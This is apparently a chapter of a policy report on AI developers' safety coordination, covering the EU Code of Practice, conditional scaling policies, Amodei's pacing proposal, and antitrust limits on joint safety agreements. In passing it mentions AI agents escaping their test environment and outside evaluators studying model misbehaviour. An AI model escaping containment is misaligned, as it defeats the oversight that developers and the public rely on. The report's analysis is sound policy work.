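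The analogy with a company fails in several ways, most importantly because Putnam's leaders need some kind of approval at home and a chief executive often needs none. Employees can object or resign, but they usually can't vote the agreement down. At Meta, where Zuckerberg has voting control, the win-set is close to whatever he will accept. The analogy is more useful after the signing, when the chief executive needs engineers, lawyers and security staff to carry out the promise. Putnam distinguishes a leader who breaks a promise deliberately from one who can't deliver it at home, and a company can break a promise in either way.

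Outsiders also know much less about a company's constraints than about a government's. Foreign diplomats can count hostile votes in a legislature, but a rival company can't check a policy director's claim that the board will never accept 30 days.

Governments can also tell each other their terms. Competing companies that do so may run into antitrust law, so they may have to rely on the convenor to find where their terms overlap. The convenor is sometimes much more powerful than the parties. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act against a developer that refuses the Code, whereas nobody at Bonn could impose a policy on West Germany.

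### A worked example: days of outside testing

Suppose three developers are negotiating how many days outsiders should have to test a model before its release. The companies and figures are invented.

| Developer | Acceptable if it acts alone | Acceptable if all rivals sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 14 to 60 days | 14 to 60 days |
| B | 0 to 30 days | 0 to 30 days |
| C | 0 to 10 days | 0 to 30 days |

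The three companies can all accept a figure if it is at least as large as the highest minimum, which is A's 14 days, and no larger than the lowest maximum. If C ignores what its rivals do, the lowest maximum is C's 10 days, so no figure works. If C can make its promise conditional on the others signing, the lowest maximum rises to 30 days, and any figure from 14 to 30 days works.

C's condition helps only if the drafter knows about it. If C's negotiator mentions only the 10-day limit, the drafter will see no overlap and may drop the clause. The drafter also has to specify that the text takes effect only once every rival has signed, or C could sign first and be bound alone.

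The final figure between 14 and 30 days depends on bargaining, which tempts companies to exaggerate their limits. If B claims it can't accept more than 20 days, the range appears to shrink to 14 to 20, and B may get a shorter test. But if B claims a limit of 12, the talks fail, even though it would have accepted 30.

If a fourth developer, D, refuses any testing, C's condition no longer holds, its limit falls back to 10 days, and the agreement collapses. D in effect has a veto over an agreement it never intended to sign. C could avoid this by changing its condition to cover only "most" rivals, but it would then risk losing customers to D.

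### How independent experts drafted the EU Code

The EU Code is the best case for seeing how positions develop, because it went through several public drafts and each company had to respond to the final text individually. The Commission gave the drafting to 13 independent experts, who served as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs. According to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups.

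The experts published drafts of the Code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes that the Commission expected the final version in May 2025, but it came out on 10 July. That left the companies about three weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August.

Developers had separate workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave them much better access than civil society had. Most of the companies' private requests have not become public, but Meta and Google objected openly. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft requirements unworkable and indicated that Meta wouldn't sign the Code as it stood. The same month Kent Walker, Google's president of global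 affairs, called the Code a step in the wrong direction. Among other things, Google objected to copyright duties and outside testing that it considered to go beyond the Act.

The final Code is lighter than the March draft, with 10 commitments on safety and security instead of 16. It still requires outside evaluation, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. These changes fit what Google and Meta wanted, but that doesn't prove that their lobbying caused them. The chairs also needed a text that smaller companies could follow, and other participants had asked for simpler wording.

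### Four answers to the same text

The final Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. The Commission's main argument for signing was practical. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in another way. Anthropic gave a more principled reason, that the Code reflected the transparency and safety it had long argued for. OpenAI presented signing as a way to bring capable and secure models to Europeans. Both companies already published safety frameworks, so the safety chapter probably required less of them than of a developer starting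 from nothing.

Google also signed everything, but it published its concerns at the same time. Walker wrote that the final version was better but still risked slowing AI in Europe. He singled out departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Unlike the reservations that states can sometimes attach to treaties, Google's statement did not exclude any clause, so Google accepted the same text as Anthropic. The statement may still help Google if it later argues for a narrow reading of the provisions he criticized.

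xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The company supported that chapter but called other parts of the Act and Code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. Because xAI could sign one chapter by itself, it didn't have to choose between accepting copyright terms it disliked and rejecting safety terms it claimed to support. It must still show in another way that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

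Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. On 18 July 2025 Kaplan wrote that it created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. According to the passage that Paul, Weiss quote, the Code is supposed to guide companies in meeting existing obligations "without creating new ones". Meta's objection still has some merit, because the Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced models, while the Code adds detail about when outsiders should do so, and the AI Office checks a signatory's conduct against that detail. A company could reasonably prefer the shorter text of the law. Meta may also have had reasons that Kaplan didn't give. It had released its main models for anyone to download, which makes them harder to monitor after release, and it was facing lawsuits over the books it had used for training.

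The list of signatories has since changed. Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Eight small firms were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA had joined. The Commission gives no reason for the departures, and some of those firms may never have trained a general-purpose model. All the large American signatories remained, and Meta and Nvidia were still absent.

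Signing also lets a company take part in later discussions about what the Code means. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that tries to make companies apply the Code consistently. A developer that wanted a lenient reading of an awkward clause would therefore have a reason to sign, although no signatory has publicly given this as its motive.

### Conditions about rivals

Some developers have made their safety policies depend on what competitors do. The clearest case is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place for a dangerous model. Semafor reported at the time that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of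 what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Time* magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors continued. A serious argument for this view is that if the most careful developer stops and a less careful one continues, the less careful one will soon have the most capable model, and the careful one will have less influence over research and regulation. The argument against it is that a promise to pause matters most when competition is close, which is when Anthropic's promise no longer applies.

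In the testing example, C accepts a longer test if its rivals do the same, so a rival can bring C in by signing. Anthropic's condition instead requires a developer to pause only if it has a significant lead, so it can never make two close competitors stop together. If two developers with about equally capable models both adopt it, neither has to pause, even if both lack adequate safeguards. If one pulls ahead, only that one has to pause, and the other can use the time to catch up.

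This matters in practice because the leading companies may be close to each other. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If the two are also roughly level, Anthropic's clause doesn't require it to pause. Another difficulty is that Anthropic judges its own lead, using information about its unreleased models that outsiders don't have.

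OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that once one such model is available, another adds little danger. Companies and regulators call this added danger "marginal risk".

The EU Code leaves less room for this reasoning. At a July 2026 meeting of the signatories' taskforce, the AI Office said that companies may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence and procedures, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. A developer that had signed the Code assuming it could relax its safeguards whenever a rival did would have had to reconsider that assumption.

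### Amodei's three steps and the replies

By September 2026, Dario Amodei was asking for a more reciprocal arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed three steps and clearly stated which of them depended on others.

The first step is "embedded evaluators", outside experts with ongoing access similar to employees'. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and asked governments to require other companies to do the same.

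The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. As Holland & Knight interpret it, this could include capability checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before the company developed or deployed it further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, the kind of training they run, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support.

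The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way to verify compliance. Amodei didn't insist that the steps happen strictly in order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he argued slowing down must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

Sam Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would adopt the same kind of evaluators. He added that the subject had been a primary topic of discussion there in recent weeks. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added a much narrower idea, that research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. Demis Hassabis also expressed support, while Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide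 coordination.

These replies sounded like agreement but committed the companies to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Altman's only specific promise covered the first step, which needed no coordination. Musk's idea would not satisfy Amodei, who worries about what models can do during training and internal use as well as after release. The companies also disagreed about legal obstacles. Anthropic proposed a limited antitrust waiver for cooperation on safety, while Chris Lehane of OpenAI thought the three companies then in talks didn't need one, according to Business Today.

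Amodei's position had changed somewhat by November. In his second essay he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. A law would solve C's problem in the testing example, since C would know that its rivals were bound too. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. He didn't mention a lead over competitors, so this sounds stronger than the company's written policy. But he wrote it in an essay and didn't specify who would decide.

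### Comparing the reasons with later conduct

Readers can reasonably suspect that all these published reasons are advocacy, because a company that signs wants credit for being responsible and one that refuses wants regulators to weaken the text. Amodei published his first essay shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Alberto mentions that the essay could be read as a marketing ploy, though he chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value. The companies' later conduct shows which promises they were willing to make sacrifices to keep, though it can't reveal their motives.

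Anthropic acted on its promise about evaluators within five weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company hardware, office space and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, although Anthropic can redact some material, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. thezvi thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full access its chief executive promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. The access METR did receive is still strong evidence that Anthropic meant its promise.

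The evidence about slowing down is weaker. METR reported on 5 November, after a separate review, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Amodei's essay came out while METR was still doing the review. METR's report shows how much Anthropic would have to change to follow its own advice, but it doesn't show that Anthropic ignored that advice, because much of the speed-up came before it. Investors could have taken faster development as good news, so publishing the finding two weeks before the listing may not have been the costly act of openness it might appear to be.

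OpenAI did less than Altman had promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "deep access" to internal models and systems, but the terms are more modest. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the assessors can't see the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain people, and that none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

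OpenAI linked these agreements to the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. They may well satisfy the Accord, whose clause on an outside auditor or evaluator is loose. This suggests a danger in joining a weaker joint agreement after making a stronger promise alone, because the company can then claim to have met the easier standard.

Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni is a critic of the company, and thezvi reports that OpenAI had dismissed him, so his account calls for some caution. The episode fits Putnam's picture of a leader whose promise meets resistance inside his own organization, but it would also fit a chief executive who never meant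 to give that much access.

Google's stated concerns about the EU Code didn't lead it to withdraw, since it was still on the Commission's list in September 2026. Meta's refusal to sign the Code is consistent with its later decision to sign the Accord, which is much vaguer and which no regulator enforces. If Meta had objected to joint safety promises as such, it would probably have refused both. Its 2025 complaint about legal uncertainty therefore looks more sincere than it might have at the time, though a company that mainly wanted to avoid outside enforcement would probably have acted the same way.

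Companies that signed the Code have still faced scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed every chapter, about safety incidents.

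## What competitors may lawfully agree

The three developers in the testing example would settle on a figure sooner if they told each other how many days they could accept. But antitrust law limits what rivals may tell each other and, more strictly, what they may agree. US law matters most because most of the leading developers are American. Any company that sells its models in Europe must also comply with EU competition law.

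### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints. It covers only joint conduct, so a developer that decides alone to hold back a model for six months does not violate it, even if the developer hopes its rivals will do the same. Two developers that agree to the delay may violate it, even if they only make a voluntary pledge, because the agreement does not have to be written or enforceable.

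Some kinds of agreement are illegal in themselves, or "per se", including price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and limiting output. A plaintiff who proves such an agreement doesn't have to show that it harmed the market, and the defendants can't argue that it did some good.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants may then show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, usually at the first step, so whether a court applies the rule of reason often decides the outcome.

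An agreement that is illegal in itself remains illegal even if the parties had good intentions. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition is dangerous.

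A court can count a joint safety agreement's benefits to customers, such as a more reliable model or a test result that makes products easier to compare, more easily than a lower risk of catastrophe for people who aren't customers. Yet that lower risk may be the main reason for the agreement. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the engineers' case may rule out weighing safety against competition altogether, and that the antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do it.

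Under the ancillary-restraints doctrine, a restraint that would be illegal by itself may be lawful if it is subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Suppose two developers set up a laboratory to look for security flaws in both their models, and each promises not to publish a flaw in the other's model for 90 days. That promise may be lawful because neither developer would open its models to the laboratory without it. If they also promised not to release new models that year, the doctrine wouldn't protect that second promise, because the laboratory could find flaws just as well without it.

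### Four acts in rising order of risk

No court has ruled on any of these acts in the AI industry, so the second column of the table is a prediction.

| Act | Likely treatment | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing incident reports | Rule of reason, low risk | The reports reveal commercial plans |
| Agreeing a test standard | Rule of reason, low to moderate risk | The standard shuts out a rival or discourages anyone from exceeding it |
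| Agreeing a minimum testing period | Uncertain | The period works as a joint delay |
| Agreeing to slow development | Probably illegal in itself | The agreement limits output |

In April 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), stated that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such sharing is similar to incident reporting. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement covered technical material, such as threat signatures and defensive measures, rather than prices, output or strategic plans. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI could have told its rivals how the agents escaped their test environment. If it had also told them when it planned to release the model, they could have used that date to plan their own launches.

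Courts usually view common standards favorably because they help buyers compare products. But established companies can use a standard against a newcomer. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a small company had invented a new safety device for boilers. An executive of its main competitor sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code, and he helped arrange an official reply implying that the device was unsafe. The competitor's salespeople then used the reply to discourage customers from buying the device. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable. AI developers could do similar damage with a test that only the largest companies can afford, or one that fails every freely downloadable model regardless of the model's capabilities.

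A minimum testing period is harder to classify. It resembles a quality standard, but it also affects when products reach the market. Suppose developer A can complete the agreed tests in 10 days and developer B needs 30. If they agree only on the tests, A can release its model 20 days sooner, and B has a reason to get faster. A 30-day minimum removes both A's head start and B's reason to get faster. The companies could reply that outside evaluators need guaranteed time, since otherwise a developer might declare its tests finished within hours. That argument could bring the minimum under the ancillary-restraints doctrine, but the companies would have to show why 10 days was too short.

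Conditional commitments make this problem worse. If C promises 30 days of testing on the condition that A and B do the same, that condition is direct evidence that C didn't decide alone.

Agreeing to slow development carries the most legal risk because, as Holland & Knight explain, a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output. The firm thinks a court would view companies very differently if they invested jointly in safety research but set their own timelines. Amodei's capability checkpoints fall between the two. A checkpoint that each developer can pass at its own speed resembles a test standard, while a shared cap on computing power directly limits what each company can build. Judges are sometimes reluctant to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar arrangement, so they might assess the agreement under the rule of reason instead. The companies would then have to show that their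 agreement to compete less benefits competition.

### The car-emissions case

Rivals can also break the law by agreeing not to do better than a standard requires. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had done this with diesel exhaust. All of them had the technology to remove nitrogen oxides from exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue makes the exhaust cleaner but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

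The carmakers held regular technical meetings from 2009 to 2014. They agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and exchanged sensitive information about both. Each therefore knew that no rival would advertise a car much cleaner than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets.

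The Commission told the companies that some of their cooperation raised no competition concerns, including standardising the AdBlue filler neck and developing a software platform for the dosing system. AI developers can make the same distinction. Rivals may agree on a common format for test results, but they restrict competition over safety if they agree not to test for more than 14 days, or not to publish more than the standard requires.

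In 1969 the Justice Department made a similar accusation against American carmakers, alleging that they had used a cooperative research programme to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without a trial. Companies may therefore join a shared research programme without wanting the research to succeed.

### Routes to legal comfort

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act appears to be the most helpful existing law. Congress passed it in 1984 to cover joint research and later extended it to joint production and standards bodies. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission face only actual damages in a private suit, instead of the usual triple damages.

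For example, if 10 million subscribers each paid $20 a month and an unlawful agreement reduced the value of their subscriptions by 5% for a year, the damage would be $120 million. Triple damages would be $360 million, and a plaintiff could in principle collect all of it from any one defendant. Notification would reduce the damages to $120 million.

The act excludes most agreements that restrict what members do in their separate research and development. It could therefore cover a joint testing laboratory but not a promise by the laboratory's members to slow their own training. The act's protection for standards bodies doesn't extend to the companies that take part in them, and a standards body must be open to the interests its standards affect. Holland & Knight describes the act's protection for pacing agreements as only partial.

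A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over the company's plan. In October 2014, the department told CyberPoint, a security firm, that it didn't intend to challenge a platform on which companies would share information about cyber threats. A letter can quickly reassure a company that has a well-defined plan, but it doesn't bind the FTC, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. The company has to describe its plan in detail, and the department normally publishes the request.

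The agencies may issue more general guidance. In December 2024, they withdrew the guidelines on collaboration among competitors that they had issued in 2000, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they were working on an update in July 2026. Guidance has some of the same limits as a letter, although Mondaq notes that courts may find it persuasive in private cases.

Only a statutory exemption can reliably stop private suits. Congress included one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies exchange threat indicators and defensive measures. But to write an exemption, Congress has to predict which conduct will need protection. If the exemption is too narrow, companies remain exposed to suits, and if it is too broad, they can use it to avoid competing.

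Government participation gives competitors the least protection from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their buying programme. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to meet tougher emissions standards than the federal government wanted. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, then dropped it about five months later.

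Rivals may lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt competition. If Congress then imposes a testing period on everyone, obeying it isn't an agreement between them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also protects voluntary agreements that the government sponsors in the interest of national defence, with officials running the meetings and keeping a record. The attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure for medical supplies in 2020.

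### The Banks-Schiff proposal

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption in 2026. It would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported that lawmakers had added the exemption to the annual defence bill by mid-September, according to Asianet Newsable.

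The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 was still unfinished at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were circulating rival drafts of chip-export rules to attach to it, and that House leaders of both parties favoured adding some. The exemption was therefore not yet law, and it is uncertain whether negotiators have kept it.

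It would remove the remaining doubt about the first act in the table, which was already the safest, but it wouldn't cover a testing period or a slowdown. The clause on Chinese companies would serve the developers' commercial interests as well as security, since they would be helping each other protect their models against foreign competitors.

### The waiver dispute of September 2026

In a 2021 article for the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how proposals for cooperation between AI developers could conflict with competition law. They considered, among other ideas, OpenAI's promise in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. Such a promise may make a dangerous race less likely, but a rival also learns from it that a major competitor will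 withdraw. Hua and Belfield suggested ways to design cooperation to reduce the legal risk.

Two years later, in *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause similar work too. They offered several versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause, and warned that some might conflict with antitrust law. Both papers were written when such an agreement was hypothetical.

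The question of what competitors may lawfully agree became a practical one on 12 September 2026, when Amodei's essay called for coordinated pacing. He wrote that the US government should mediate or at least enable discussions between the companies, which would require "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Huamani, Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting. On 15 September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane took the same view of the company's ongoing safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

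Amodei and Lehane weren't necessarily disagreeing about the law. Lehane was describing safety talks already under way, which could stay within the first two acts in the table, while Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of development. Amodei's wording leaves a gap, though, because a waiver for conversations might protect the companies while they discussed a limit but not once they adopted it.

On the day Lehane spoke, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Regulation can keep newcomers out, and an exemption would then let the established companies stop competing with each other. Ferguson said he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer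 Cohere, objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. Cohere is a smaller competitor, so he has an interest in the outcome, but smaller competitors are also the most likely to suffer if he is right.

Former officials were just as sceptical. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing law already covers dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, and that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law already permits it. Mondaq interprets his concern to be that an exemption could shelter a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

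The critics were right that the companies could do a lot without a waiver. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, makes the same point from the companies' side in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But Kanter's argument also assumes that each developer can be careful by itself without losing too many customers to a careless one. If it can't, someone has to impose rules on both, and antitrust law leaves that mainly to Congress.

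The request may also have been wider than Amodei's phrase suggested. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That exemption would cover the fourth act in the table, so Ferguson's suspicion applies to it much more strongly than to the Banks-Schiff proposal.

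Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging. He said the existing framework could accommodate coordination on safety, and promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, business review letters or both. Because the Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names, the answers are better evidence of which arguments lawyers find plausible than of what the profession thinks. One expert said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the incentives to protect the public.

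### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion* names them as the lawyers Charles Buist, Nick Spetsas and Cheyenne Hunt, along with Christine Bullock. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs claim that Amodei's essay and his rivals' supportive replies amounted to a public agreement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they trace the coordination to the July statement by senior employees about competitive pressure. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. In the complaint, they call the alleged agreement a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability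 with collective restraint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

The plaintiffs' first difficulty is proving an agreement. Section 1 requires a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. The replies to Amodei were vague about pacing, and nobody named a speed, a date or a limit on computing power. The July statement shows why the companies might want to act together, but it also called on governments to support a slowdown, and the plaintiffs accept that this appeal was lawful.

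The companies' later conduct doesn't help the plaintiffs much either. METR's November report found that Anthropic had sped up. OpenAI did pause some training, but it started before Amodei's essay and had its own break-in to deal with. But a public exchange of promises can amount to an agreement, and Lehane confirmed that three of the four defendants had been talking for weeks. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages and notes of those talks, which might show whether there was an agreement.

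The subscribers claim they will get less for their money because the models will improve more slowly. They sued six days after the alleged agreement, too soon for much measurable loss. Plaintiffs who want an injunction only have to show a threatened loss, but they still need a plausible account of which improvements they would otherwise have had. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements to be the default search engine held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search would have been available otherwise. The AI subscribers don't need that much evidence at the start of their case, but they would eventually. They also accept that AI development should slow for safety, which makes it awkward to seek compensation for the slowdown.

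The Legal 500 update, published on 8 November, reports no ruling in the case. The claims remain allegations, and a court could dismiss them because the September statements are too vague, without deciding whether a more specific pacing agreement would be legal.

### The Accord is not a waiver

Eleven days after the subscribers sued, executives of all four defendants signed the Accord, which included a promise of regular meetings. President Trump signed it too, which may make it look like the waiver Amodei had asked for.

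The Accord doesn't exempt its signatories from the Sherman Act, because a president can't grant an exemption by signing a voluntary text with companies. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* made a similar argument and lost. The Defense Production Act offers protection only after formal findings and procedures, and an agreement that went from a dinner to signature in about a week could hardly have met those requirements. The Accord also calls for meetings about standards and best practices, so even a generous reading wouldn't cover an agreement to slow down.

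The president's public endorsement of the meetings probably gives the companies some protection in practice, because the federal agencies would find it embarrassing to sue over them. That protection could end when the administration leaves office. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to claim damages, so a subscriber could sue in 2030 over something the companies agreed in late 2026. State attorneys general can also bring federal antitrust claims for their residents, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won five more of those offices in November. The president's approval also does not bind the European Commission.

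Nvidia's presence complicates the meetings because it supplies chips to the industry, and a developer's chip orders reveal a lot about how much training it plans. If developers discussed their orders at the meetings, they would show their rivals how fast they intended to proceed. Jensen Huang, who signed the pledge for Nvidia, is again responsible for it, since the board reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November, 11 days after he resigned.

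### A procedure for meetings

A good procedure makes engineers less likely to enter an unlawful agreement by accident, though it can't make such an agreement lawful. Mondaq recommends defining the project narrowly, limiting exchanges of sensitive information and keeping each company's decisions independent. The steps below apply that advice to AI developers, with details drawn from ordinary antitrust practice.

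1. **Agenda.** Lawyers approve a written agenda before the meeting. "Detecting agents that leave a test environment" is specific enough. "Pacing" is not.
2. **People.** Companies send safety and security staff. Those who set prices, schedule releases or order chips stay away.
3. **Counsel.** An antitrust lawyer attends throughout, including any informal session, and can stop the discussion.
4. **Excluded subjects.** Nobody discusses prices, customers, release dates, training schedules, planned computing power, pay or hiring. If a safety problem can't be explained without mentioning an unreleased model, counsel decides beforehand how much detail is necessary.
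5. **Record.** Someone keeps accurate minutes, including any objection and any point at which a participant left.
6. **Separate decisions.** Each company takes a proposed standard home, decides whether to adopt it and writes down its own reasons. It doesn't tell the others its answer in advance, and it remains free to do more than the standard asks.

The last step is hard to combine with a conditional commitment, because C can't decide separately and also wait to learn what A and B will do. A government convenor could collect the answers in confidence and publish only the final list of signatories. That would limit what the companies learn about each other, but it might not protect them if each knew that its answer depended on the others'. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a suit alleging that Atlantic City casino-hotels had fixed room rates through shared pricing software. According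 to Legal 500, the court relied partly on the allegation that each casino knew its competitors were feeding confidential data into the same system. Developers that send their testing plans to the same evaluator could face a similar argument if the evaluator shares those plans with the others or recommends a common schedule.

Several signs suggest that the procedure has failed. An internal memo might cite a rival's unannounced release date. Engineers might continue the discussion in a private chat after the lawyer has left, or a company that wanted to test for longer might drop the idea after hearing that nobody else would. A sudden switch to identical delays after a meeting is also suspicious, but it can be innocent, because a serious accident at one developer gives the others the same reason to test for longer. It would help a court tell the difference if each company had written down and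 dated its own reasons before learning what the others had decided.

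## How developers coordinate through an industry body

The organizer of a joint agreement often moves on to other work after companies sign it. An industry body has its own staff and meets regularly, so developers can use it to work out what a vague promise requires and to revise the answer as models change. Each member gives up some control by joining.

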